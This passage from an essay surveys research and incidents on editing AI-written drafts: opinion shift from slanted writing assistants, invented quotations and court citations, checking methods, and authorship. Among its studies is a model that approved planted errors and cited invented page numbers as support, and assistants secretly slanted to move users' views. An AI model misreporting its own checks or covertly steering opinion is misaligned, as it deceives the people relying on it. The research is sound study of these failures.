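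Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected opinions to be fairly flexible, and they gave the model a strong slant. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. People may resist more on subjects they care about, and ordinary models are rarely this one-sided.

Two later preregistered experiments addressed the first of these limits. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about divisive public issues with a biased assistant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position.

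PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the assistant's words, so an editor who checked only the model's sentences would have had none to check in their texts.

The experiments also tested whether the assistant changed people's opinions simply by giving them arguments they hadn't considered. A fixed list of the arguments had a weaker effect than suggestions that appeared while people wrote, so new information may explain part of the shift but doesn't seem to explain all of it. Jakesch and colleagues had suggested that people may infer their opinions partly from what they find themselves writing. If people who accepted no suggestions also changed their minds, that can't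 be the whole explanation either, although the suggestions may have influenced what they wrote in their own words.

Warnings didn't help. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both this research and the 2023 experiment, as saying the team told people before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped". A warning had also failed to protect the clinicians in the chest X-ray research. People who get a general warning still don't know which of their thoughts to distrust.

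### When belief moves with the draft

If an editor's belief has moved towards the draft, the editor will underestimate an error of stance when comparing the two. If the belief has moved all the way, the editor will find no error.

Suppose a writer's opinion is at 2 on a five-point scale and the draft puts it at 4. If reading the draft moves the writer's opinion a quarter of the way, to 2.5, a gap of 1.5 points remains, which most people would notice. If the draft is at 2.6 instead, the same proportional shift narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.45. The writer could easily have missed the original gap, and the smaller one is even easier to miss.

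On this assumption, belief shift makes small errors harder to see but doesn't hide large ones. But the average could conceal bigger effects on some people. If a quarter of writers adopt the draft's opinion completely and the rest keep their own, the average shift is the same, but the writers who changed their minds will find nothing wrong even with the draft at 4.

Writers who compare a draft with what they thought before seeing it may misremember their earlier opinion. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have made people stick to it. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with much the same opinions, but their reports of those opinions differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the treatment. The paper mentions this as a flaw in the measure.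 It also suggests that some people remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the ones they had just been helped to write, so a writer who wants a reliable record would need to make it before opening the draft.

People work out what they think partly by writing, so changing one's mind along the way isn't an error in itself. Somebody who starts a column in favour of the death penalty and meets a good argument against it can end up honestly opposed to it. The experiments are uncomfortable because the researchers chose the direction of the change with a hidden instruction, and most participants didn't know they had been pushed. If the instruction had favoured the other side, some of the same people would have left with the opposite opinion and felt just as sure that it was theirs.

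Participants in these experiments wrote their own posts while suggestions appeared, whereas someone who edits a model draft starts with a finished text. A finished draft might change minds less, since fixed text had a weaker effect, or it might change them more, since it contains far more of the model's argument and the editor has to read all of it. Researchers could test this by recording people's opinions, giving them a slanted draft a week later to edit into their own view, and then asking for their opinions again. They could then compare the edited text with both answers to separate the errors that editors missed from those that had become their beliefs.

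### Ownership and memory

A writer who doesn't feel that a text is theirs has a reason to check it closely, or to say that a model helped, but may do neither. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short personal texts with a model. Participants tended not to consider themselves the owners of text the model had generated, but they also tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. Those with more influence over the text felt more ownership of it.

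The participants had little at stake, and people are used to signing cards whose verse somebody else wrote, so this shouldn't be read simply as dishonesty. Participants also gave similar reasons for not crediting AI and for not crediting supposed human ghostwriters. But the result does mean that feeling no ownership of a text won't reliably stop people from signing it. In the Maryland study, too, ownership mattered about equally in the decisions of people who wanted to keep editing model drafts and people who preferred to write alone.

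The study found that influence over a text increases people's sense of ownership. Rewording a draft gives editors a sense of having worked on it, which may make them less suspicious of the claims they left unchanged. The study didn't test this effect.

An editor who remembers which sentences came from the model could check those more carefully. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 54 people wrote essays in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tool. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

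That is a large difference even for such small groups, but it may be simply because people who paste in a paragraph have spent less time on it than people who typed it. Many careful authors also couldn't quote their own work from last month. Someone who can't quote a sentence may still remember its claim, which is what an editor needs to remember.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025), by Zindulka and colleagues, is more relevant because it tested whether people remember where their material came from. In this preregistered experiment, 184 people came up with ideas and developed them into short texts, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts had involved the AI. They were less accurate about work that had involved it, and accuracy fell most when the AI had supplied only the idea or only the text. People who edit model drafts usually work in this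 mixed way. If they return to a text after a week to recheck the model's sentences, they may no longer know which ones those are.

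## Errors that reached print and court

Some errors in model drafts get past the writer and everyone else who reads the text before publication. When an outsider finds one, the resulting correction, interview or court order often describes how it went unnoticed.

### The quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026, the American media executive Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about how AI affects truth. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald, reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the Times reviewed. Rosenbaum took full responsibility. He said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, which the book's acknowledgements disclosed.

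The errors varied in kind:

| Person quoted | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She said she had never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | She said neither of two quotations was in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | She said it in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first half was accurate, but he said he hadn't used the exact words in the second |

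A quick search might have exposed the Swisher quotation. But a checker who searched for Broussard's words could have found that she did say them and stopped there, and the first half of McIntyre's quotation would also have passed a search. A checker had to open each cited source and compare every word to catch all four problems.

Futurism reports that the book went through multiple rounds of editing and fact-checking. It also quotes Rosenbaum telling Ars Technica that the double-checking was done "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". He said they thought "it looks right", double-checked the material and still made a mistake.

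It's unclear from that account whether anyone compared the quotations with their sources. If the checkers only looked again at whether the quotations seemed plausible, they were unlikely to catch the ones a model had invented, which usually do seem plausible. It's also impossible to tell how good "not a hundred percent" was, because although the book contains many accurate quotations, nobody has published how many false ones the checkers removed.

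Barrett could tell that her quotations were wrong without looking them up. She said that she would never describe emotions as reactions to truth, and that the invented passages misstated her science. But McIntyre thought the passages invented for him could fairly describe his work "without the quotation marks". An editor who doesn't know the two scholars' work well would struggle to tell whose views had been misrepresented.

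### How a summary became a quotation

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* says that the article, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, attributed the remark to a speech in March. On 1 May the Times replaced it with words from a speech Poilievre had given in April. In a note reproduced in Willison (2026), the editors said that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views that an AI tool had "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

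A summary can be fair even if the person never used any of its words. A writer who puts it in quotation marks also claims that the person chose those words, and one who names a speech as the source claims that the person said them on that occasion.

Suppose a politician has said at length that members who change parties betray their voters, and a summary says that he regards them as turncoats. Whether "turncoats" is too strong is a matter of judgement. But if the summary puts the word in quotation marks and he never said it, a recording of the speech can prove the summary false. An editor who reads only for sense may miss the error, because the politician's opinion seems the same with or without the quotation marks.

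A reader apparently questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after the article appeared, more than two weeks before the correction. If the Times had printed the summary without quotation marks, that reader would have had much less to object to, even if "turncoats" was harsher than anything Poilievre had said. According to the note, he didn't use the word in the April speech, but the note doesn't address whether the summary was fair.

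### Invented cases in court filings

Courts are unusually good at exposing fabrications because lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look those decisions up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and academic, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, most often fake citations.

The database listed fewer than 700 cases in December 2025 and more than 1,500 in June 2026, according to the Irish Times, though Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives 712 for December. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which counted the entries in a downloaded copy.

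Of these, 1,492 came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587, or 39%. Most of the rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

The lawyers' cases are more informative about professional editing, because a lawyer knows how to check a decision and has a duty to do so, while someone without a lawyer may not know how to look one up or that a chatbot can invent one. Yet American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

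The total can keep growing while new cases become less frequent. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. People may have started checking more carefully, models may have invented fewer citations, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation they find.

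### The Oregon winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to the largest penalty in the database for an American case involving lawyers. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs over five months containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge, Mark Clarke, calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

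According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), Clarke ordered two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204.38, including a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 towards the defendants' legal fees. He also struck out the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. His orders date from December 2025 and March 2026, and the case was still ongoing in October. Most penalties are far smaller. The median was $3,000 across the 158 American entries involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure.

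LexBlog reports that Clarke saw "persuasive" evidence that one of the plaintiffs, Ms Couvrette, had written the briefs herself. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, signed them. A second lawyer, Timothy Murphy, was there to make sure Brigandi followed the local court's rules, and said it had never occurred to him that Brigandi might be signing briefs written by the client. Any of the three could have looked up the cases, but extra reviewers add little protection if each assumes that somebody else has checked.

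Charlotin describes how Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, took three nonexistent cases from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and gave them to his attorney, who put them in a filing. The two had misunderstood who was supposed to verify the cases. Another of Cohen's lawyers discovered the mistake and told the court.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented legislative text and relied on statements from people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court said the original draft should never have gone on the record. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

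### Corrections that left the problem in place

After the fake cases in the winery briefs came to light, the plaintiffs' side deleted them but kept the statements of law that had cited them. Clarke found that this was not a correction and called it a coverup, according to Vaquill. Deleting an invented source leaves the claim just as firm but unsupported, so it is an overstatement unless the writer finds a real source or weakens the claim.

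The Mississippi court made a similar mistake when it called its errors "clerical" and said they didn't affect its core reasoning. Rosenbaum also said his errors didn't diminish the larger questions in his book. A writer may be right about this, since a true claim can have a false citation, but they can't know until they find good support for the claim.

In a New York appeal, LeTennier's lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* says the papers contained 23 fake citations and many misrepresentations, and that the lawyer filed many of the fakes after learning of the problem. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations. If the 23 fakes were the other 10%, there were about 230 citations, and the judges and the other side couldn't safely rely on any of them without checking it.

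The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk for a Louisiana lawyer caught invented quotations in a brief that Claude had drafted. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. Either the clerk had missed these seven or the rewriting had introduced them, so the whole new version needed checking. The lawyer had to pay a $1,000 fine and take a three-hour course.

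### How many errors never come to light

Charlotin states that the database doesn't cover all fake citations in court filings. It includes a case only if a court noticed a problem and discussed it in more than a passing reference. Nobody knows how many faulty filings went unnoticed, or how many faulty drafts lawyers corrected before filing.

Without those numbers, the database can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Suppose that every fake citation lawyers filed in the United States in 2026 was discovered, and that the 361 entries came from 1,000 drafts with invented citations. Lawyers would then have corrected 64% of the faulty drafts before filing. If there were 100,000 faulty drafts, they would have corrected 99.6%. Any fakes that courts missed would lower both figures.

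Tests of models suggest that faulty drafts are common, at least when the model works without a legal database. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports an experiment that gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to successive free versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. If each citation carried that risk independently, about three in four drafts with 20 citations would contain at least one fake. This rate is for unedited drafts, however, and lawyers who use newer models or specialised legal tools may start with better drafts.

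The public cases also mix people who checked badly with people who didn't check at all. The Louisiana lawyer didn't read the final brief, and the Times's note implies that its reporter never compared the quotation with a speech. These cases show that people skip checking even when their reputation is at stake, but they provide little evidence about whether a careful editor would have caught the errors. The experiments with faulty drafts measure that more directly.

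### Why overstatement has no complainant

For nearly all of these errors, somebody had an interest in exposing them and an easy way to do it. Swisher could send a text message denying her quotation. Opposing lawyers can search for a cited case and show the judge that it doesn't exist.

News coverage has the same bias toward errors that somebody can prove. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes a running list of scandals, and its September 2026 entries are all of this kind: invented authors, an apparently fake art therapist and a reporter's byline on a story she hadn't written.

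An article that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" overstates the finding without misquoting anyone. The researcher may never see the article, or may be pleased by it. A reader who notices has to argue about the strength of the evidence, and an editor is less likely to print a correction about that than about a false quotation. So the small number of public complaints about overstatement in model drafts is poor evidence that overstatement is rare.

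Exaggerated precedents should come to light in court, since a lawyer gains by exposing the other side's exaggerations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. The misrepresentations could include overstatements, but some are much cruder. In an appeal against the city of Long Beach, for example, a lawyer cited two real decisions to support claims about the removal of children from their parents, though neither decision had anything to do with that subject.

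Lawyers also exaggerated precedents long before they had chatbots, so a mild exaggeration gives a judge no particular reason to suspect AI. The entries in Charlotin's database for mid-February to late September 2024 are consistent with this. In a copy that held 1,398 cases, 11 decisions from that period involved misrepresentation. Nine also involved invented material or false quotations, and in the other two the court already knew that the party had relied on ChatGPT. A brief that only overstated its precedents would probably never have entered the database.

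None of these cases is a well-documented example of an editor failing to notice that a model had dropped a hedge or exception. A somewhat closer case is Columbia Journalism Review's complaint that Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor-in-chief, had published a write-up of one of its issues containing AI distortions. Even in that case, the magazine complained after a Dutch freelancer had alerted it, and it knew its own work and could compare the write-up with it.

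Tobitt reports an August 2026 case at the Financial Times in which the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft of a column. The model could easily have removed nuance. The newspaper's note covered the breach of its AI rules, but not whether the shorter version had lost a condition or made a claim firmer. Finding out would require comparing the two versions and asking Hausmann which changes he had meant to accept.

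## Ways of checking that go beyond reading the draft

Rosenbaum said that the quotations in his book had looked right. An editor who reads only the draft often has little to go on except whether it looks right. Other ways of checking give the editor something to consider alongside the draft, such as a warning, an earlier version, a source or their own record of what they believed.

### Highlighting likely errors

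The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested highlighting in a field experiment with 140 of the firm's research staff (the number is from Chakraborty (2024), *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, participants had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. They received ChatGPT's text and the prompts that produced it, and could consult any source and use as much of the text as they liked.

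One group saw likely errors highlighted in orange. Below the draft, they also saw material from the prompt that the draft had left out, shown in blue. A second group saw the same things and also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other information sources. A control group saw no highlighting.

The control group missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second. These figures are relative, so if the other groups missed 40 of every 100 errors in the first task, the control group missed about 52. For omissions, the article gives absolute catch rates of 17% without highlighting, 48% with all three colours and 54% with only orange and blue.

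All three colours together added 43% to the time for the first task and 61% to the second. Orange and blue alone made no statistically significant difference.

The blue text probably helped so much because it put the missing material on the page. But it covered only material from the prompt, so it couldn't have revealed an exception in a source that the prompt never mentioned. The tool was also hypothetical. People and algorithms prepared the highlights together, so a fully automatic detector might do worse.

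Participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say they had become more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline interprets this as overconfidence. It could equally mean that people followed the colours without learning anything general about errors, and reported this accurately.

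A bigger worry is that people may trust the unmarked text more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. Headlines without a warning seemed more accurate to these people than to people who saw no warnings at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that unlabelled headlines were unchecked. Accenture's purple highlighting may have prevented this effect in the same way, but the version that included it was also the slow one.

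The Accenture experiment left some planted errors unhighlighted, which could have shown whether people missed them more often when other errors were highlighted. The article doesn't report those results separately.

Sarti and colleagues give results for each planted error in their translation experiment. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the errors, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. Four times, a highlighting method failed to mark an error in either language. In three of these cases, translators using that method still corrected the error more often than those without highlights. In the fourth, all six translators without highlights corrected an addition to the text, but only three of the six whose tool had left it unmarked did so. These groups are too small to confirm the danger or rule it out.

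Highlighting an error doesn't guarantee a correction either. One method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators corrected only 60% of them. The method also highlighted 16% to 20% of the text, and several translators complained that the highlights often weren't on real mistakes.

That method relied on the translation model's own uncertainty, and similar tools exist for language models. *SpanUQ* describes one of them and its serious limitation. A model that repeats the same false claim in every answer will appear certain of it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with a model's help. They were right 66% of the time without uncertainty markings and 62% to 65% with them, not a significant difference.

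### Comparing versions line by line

If a model has revised the writer's own text, software can compare the two versions and mark every deletion and insertion. When "may have cut" becomes "cut", the software shows "may have" crossed out. A deleted exception shows up the same way, so the editor doesn't have to remember it was there.

Comparing the edited draft with the earlier version works best after a light edit. The models in the essay study replaced so much of the students' vocabulary that a comparison would have marked almost every line, and the editor would have had to read both versions in full. Asking for a few changes at a time keeps the comparison readable. Comparison cannot help with a draft that a model wrote from a prompt alone, because there is no earlier version.

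Comparing versions matters more when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. After two edits, three of the leading models had lost or corrupted 3% to 6% of the content. After 20, those three had lost or corrupted an average of 25%. The documents ranged from recipes to music notation, so these rates may not apply to ordinary prose, and newer models may do better. But someone who checked only the change they had asked for would miss damage elsewhere in the document.

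A comparison can also show an editor that the model has added a hotel, but the editor still has to find out whether the hotel exists. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested InkSync, an editing program built on GPT-4 that shows each suggestion as a tracked change for the writer to accept or dismiss. In one of its studies, 35 people customised a travel agency's emails using a model that the researchers had instructed to put subtle factual errors into about half of its replies. Participants could see every change but kept out only 23.4% of the false ones.

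The researchers then added a warning to any edit that introduced new information, and a button that suggested web searches. With these additions, participants kept out 43.5% of the false edits. When someone also audited the model's contributions to the finished email, the two stages together stopped or detected 73% of them.

The warning only requires the model to detect that a claim is new, not to judge whether it is true. The researchers labelled 200 edits and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. Each check took participants 44 seconds on average, so 20 claims would take about 15 minutes. The claims they checked were mostly facts about travel that a web search could settle. The study didn't measure whether people restored a hedge such as "perhaps" when an edit had removed it.

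### Listing claims and tracing each to a source

In a fuller version of this check, the editor divides the whole draft into separate claims and finds the passage that supports each one. Suppose a model has drafted this paragraph about the invented migraine trial:

> In a trial of 38 adults, a new migraine drug cut migraine days by about four a month, and Ostrell and Vane found the same in a larger trial in 2019. A third of those who took it felt sick, so doctors should be slow to prescribe it.

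| Claim in the draft | What the editor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 38 adults | The source agrees | Correct |
| The drug cut migraine days | The source has "may have cut" | Overstatement, exposed only if the editor compares the wording |
| The cut was about four days a month | The source gives two | Factual error exposed |
| Ostrell and Vane found the same in 2019 | No such trial exists | Fabrication exposed |
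| A third of those who took it felt sick | The source agrees | Correct |
| Doctors should be slow to prescribe it | No source supports this | Stance shift exposed if the writer asks whether they believe it |
| (nothing) | The drug didn't help patients over 65 | Omission left in place |

An editor could easily miss the overstatement by writing "drug reduces migraine days" on the list, finding a sentence in the source about fewer migraine days, and ticking the claim off. Copying the draft's exact words onto the list makes it easier to see that "may have" is missing.

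To find an omission, the editor has to list the source's claims and look for each one in the draft, because a list of the draft's own claims won't include what was left out. This is a lot of work for a long research paper, and the writer will have been right to leave out most of the missing claims.

A citation from the model can speed up the search, but the editor still has to open the source. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers about a supplied set of documents contained unsupported material, including a claim that did not appear in the document cited for it. Google's NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, included unsupported material in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. The samples are small, but the results suggest that tools designed to cite sources make fewer such errors, though they still make some.

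Pointing to evidence can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. Highlighting made checking faster but tended to make the students accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

Having a model do the tracing is riskier still. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports a test in which researchers put errors into a table of data from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every entry that the researchers had swapped between columns or rows, and cited page numbers in support of them. It also approved three of four random passages unrelated to their supposed sources, and invented page numbers for two of them. An editor who saw those page numbers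 might reasonably have thought that the entries had been checked against the sources.

### Stating confidence before opening the draft

Before the model drafts anything, a columnist can write down how sure they are that a policy worked, since they can't look this up in a source later. The note might read "probably worked, about 70%; less sure about rural areas". If the draft then states flatly that the policy worked, the columnist can compare that claim with a note the draft can't have influenced. This should help most with overstatement and stance shift, including cases where the writer's opinion has changed since writing the note.

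The method takes a few minutes and covers only the points the writer thinks of in advance. It won't expose a wrong date unless the writer already knew the right one, and it doesn't help somebody who wants a summary instead of reading the paper, because they have no belief about the paper to record.

The evidence for it is indirect. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded people working with a model that sometimes gave them planted misinformation. Those who accepted less of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the model's answer, while those who accepted more kept returning to the model's answers. But careful people may read instructions closely and also catch more errors, without the close reading being the cause. The emergency physicians in Seoul, who wrote their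 own notes first, mostly ended up close to the model's wording anyway.

Researchers could test this method by asking participants how confident they are in a set of claims and, a week later, giving them a draft that overstates some of those claims. Only half the participants would see their earlier answers while editing. If the method works, that half should restore more of the missing hedges.

### Asking another model for criticism

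Asking a second model what is wrong with a draft takes almost no effort. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were omissions.

Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also accumulate as an editor consults more models. *To Err Is Human* (2025) counted them for a checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the flags, or 83%, and considered 86 of the mistakes substantive. An editor would read about five flags per paper to find one or two mistakes that mattered. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, and a slightly lower share of those in ordinary text.

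Other critics have done much worse. Two older open models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found 12.1% of 145 errors in manuscripts when asked for a normal review, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Neither found any reversed trends under the normal request. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), review systems also struggled to find contradictions that a model had inserted into papers, even though human raters thought about a third of a sample of them fit poorly with the surrounding sentences.

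Omissions seem particularly hard to fix with better instructions. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy on models that judge clinical notes, including different prompts, repeated votes and a program that rewrote the prompt. None made the models good enough to use. Asking a model whether two versions match isn't a reliable check either, since GPT 5.4's judgements accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in Laban and colleagues' more detailed scores.

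All these tests measure what the critic finds, but the editor still has to act on it. If a critic finds 70% of the errors and the editor believes half of its correct flags, the editor corrects only 35% of the errors. An editor who believes a false flag may also spoil a correct sentence.

A critic may be better at showing an editor where to look than at deciding what is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Disagreement between two models could similarly prompt an editor to check the source, though the models may also agree on something false.

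### Rewriting from scratch

In March 2026, the editor Justis Mills described revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers. He gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments, and the new abstract it wrote looked good to him when he skimmed it. While then writing his own version from scratch, he noticed that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and emphasised points that weren't very important.

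Writing may reveal more than skimming because a writer with a blank page and a word limit has to decide what the paper's main point is and what to leave out, and can then see where the draft differs.

This is one editor's account of one abstract, and he gave it as part of an argument against using model prose at all. He compared rewriting with skimming, so a slow second reading might have revealed the same problems. Nobody else judged which abstract represented the paper better. In the essay trial, light users kept their meaning, which is consistent with his experience, but they chose how much of the model's text to use.

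Someone who rewrites the draft still has to check facts against the source. Rewriting also uses up most of the time the draft was supposed to save, although Mills still found Claude's version useful as a reminder of the paper and a list of what the reviewers wanted.

To test the method, researchers could plant errors in model-written abstracts: a wrong number, a missing hedge, a missing exception and a misplaced emphasis. They would randomly assign editors to revise the draft, to read it and then write their own version, or to write without seeing it. All the editors would have the paper and the same amount of time, so extra time couldn't explain differences between the groups. The papers' authors would say in advance which findings mattered most. Judges who didn't know how each abstract was written would then count both planted and new errors in the finished abstracts.

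### Which methods reach which errors

In the table, "measured" means an experiment counted errors of that kind, "argued" means the case rests on how the method works or on one person's experience, and "unknown" means neither experiment nor argument gives a clear answer. The measured figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Factual errors | Overstatement | Omission | Stance shift or misplaced emphasis |
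|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Measured: helps | Unknown | Measured: catch rate rose from 17% to 48–54% | Unknown |
| Comparing versions | Measured: 23% of false edits kept out | Argued: shows deleted hedges | Argued: shows deleted text | Argued: helps after a light edit |
| Tracing claims | Measured: 44% kept out with warnings and searches, 73% stopped or detected with an audit | Argued: helps if the editor compares exact wording | Argued: helps only when working from source to draft | Argued: exposes unsupported advice, but not a change of emphasis |
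| Stating confidence first | Argued: little help | Argued: helps | Argued: helps with points the writer recorded | Argued: helps |
| Asking another model | Measured: ranges from poor to good | Unknown | Measured: a persistent weakness | Unknown |
| Rewriting from scratch | Argued: repeats errors the writer hasn't checked | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: one editor's report |

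## Whether an edited draft is the writer's own assertion

Readers usually take a signed text as a guide to what its writer believes, how firmly, and why, so a draft that matches its sources can still mislead them about the writer. Critics of model-written prose argue that the text often remains a poor guide even after editing. Defenders reply that anyone who has read a text carefully and agrees with it has made it their own. Much of this argument has taken place on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, whose moderators changed their rules on model-written posts in 2026.

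### Three meanings of authorship

"Author" can mean whoever wrote the words of a text, whoever controlled what it claims, or whoever is accountable for it. Someone who writes a letter alone fills all three roles, so the distinction makes no difference in that case.

A petition is different because the organiser writes it and perhaps ten thousand people sign it without changing a word. A neighbour can fairly ask any signer why they support the demand, but nobody would conclude from the word "urgent" that every signer had considered "important" and rejected it.

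| | Who originated the words | Who controlled the content | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter written alone | The writer | The writer | The writer |
| Petition | The organiser | The organiser, since others can only sign or refuse | Everyone who signs |
| Political speech | Usually a speechwriter | The politician, who can change any line | The politician |
| Edited model draft | Mostly the model | The editor, as far as they notice what it claims | The editor |
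| Model-written court brief, filed unread | The model | Nobody | The lawyer |

*Vouching* means presenting a statement as one you believe and will answer for. A lawyer who files an unread brief has vouched for it but has not controlled what it says, and judges fine lawyers for this. The dispute over edited drafts is mostly about how much control people need over a text before they can honestly vouch for it, and whether editing gives them that much.

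### What an assertion commits a speaker to

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that people should assert something only if they know it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any flat statement, and why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. On Williamson's view, even a very high probability isn't enough. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets and nobody has announced the result, I shouldn't tell you flatly that your ticket has lost.

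Other philosophers find this too strict and require only justified belief or good evidence. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it to her class because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Most people would say she has done her job properly. An editor who privately doubts a well-supported claim but leaves it in a draft is in much the same position.

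Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that telling people something means giving them your word and so accepting responsibility for its truth. If I see you leave home with an umbrella, I have evidence that you expect rain, but you haven't told me anything. An editor who overlooks a sentence in a draft hasn't knowingly given their word on it, although readers are entitled to assume that they have.

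These views concern the speaker's evidence for a claim and willingness to take responsibility for it. Someone can have both when a model wrote the sentence, so none of these views requires speakers to compose their own sentences.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT, argues that people who assert something also imply that it is relevant, that it represents their views, and that they will keep thinking about it if questioned. Readers remember who has been right or wrong and trust people accordingly. A writer who turns out to be wrong therefore can't avoid damage to their reputation by explaining that a model wrote the sentence.

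### Why identical texts can tell readers different things

TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text, often more than about the words, and that as of 2025, text from a language model had no such thinking behind it. Such text therefore can't do the job that a person's writing does, so TsviBT concludes that people shouldn't share or read it as if somebody had written it.

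TsviBT argues that what readers should conclude from an article, and how they should deal with its writer, depends on how the words came about, even though readers see only the text and two people could publish identical articles after thinking in completely different ways. Readers may want to ask why the writer believes something or which alternatives they rejected.

Suppose that half of the columnists who write about a policy are convinced it worked, and the other half only lean toward that view. Suppose also that, when they write unaided, 90% of the convinced columnists and 20% of the unsure ones state flatly that it worked. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a columnist who says so flatly is convinced is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

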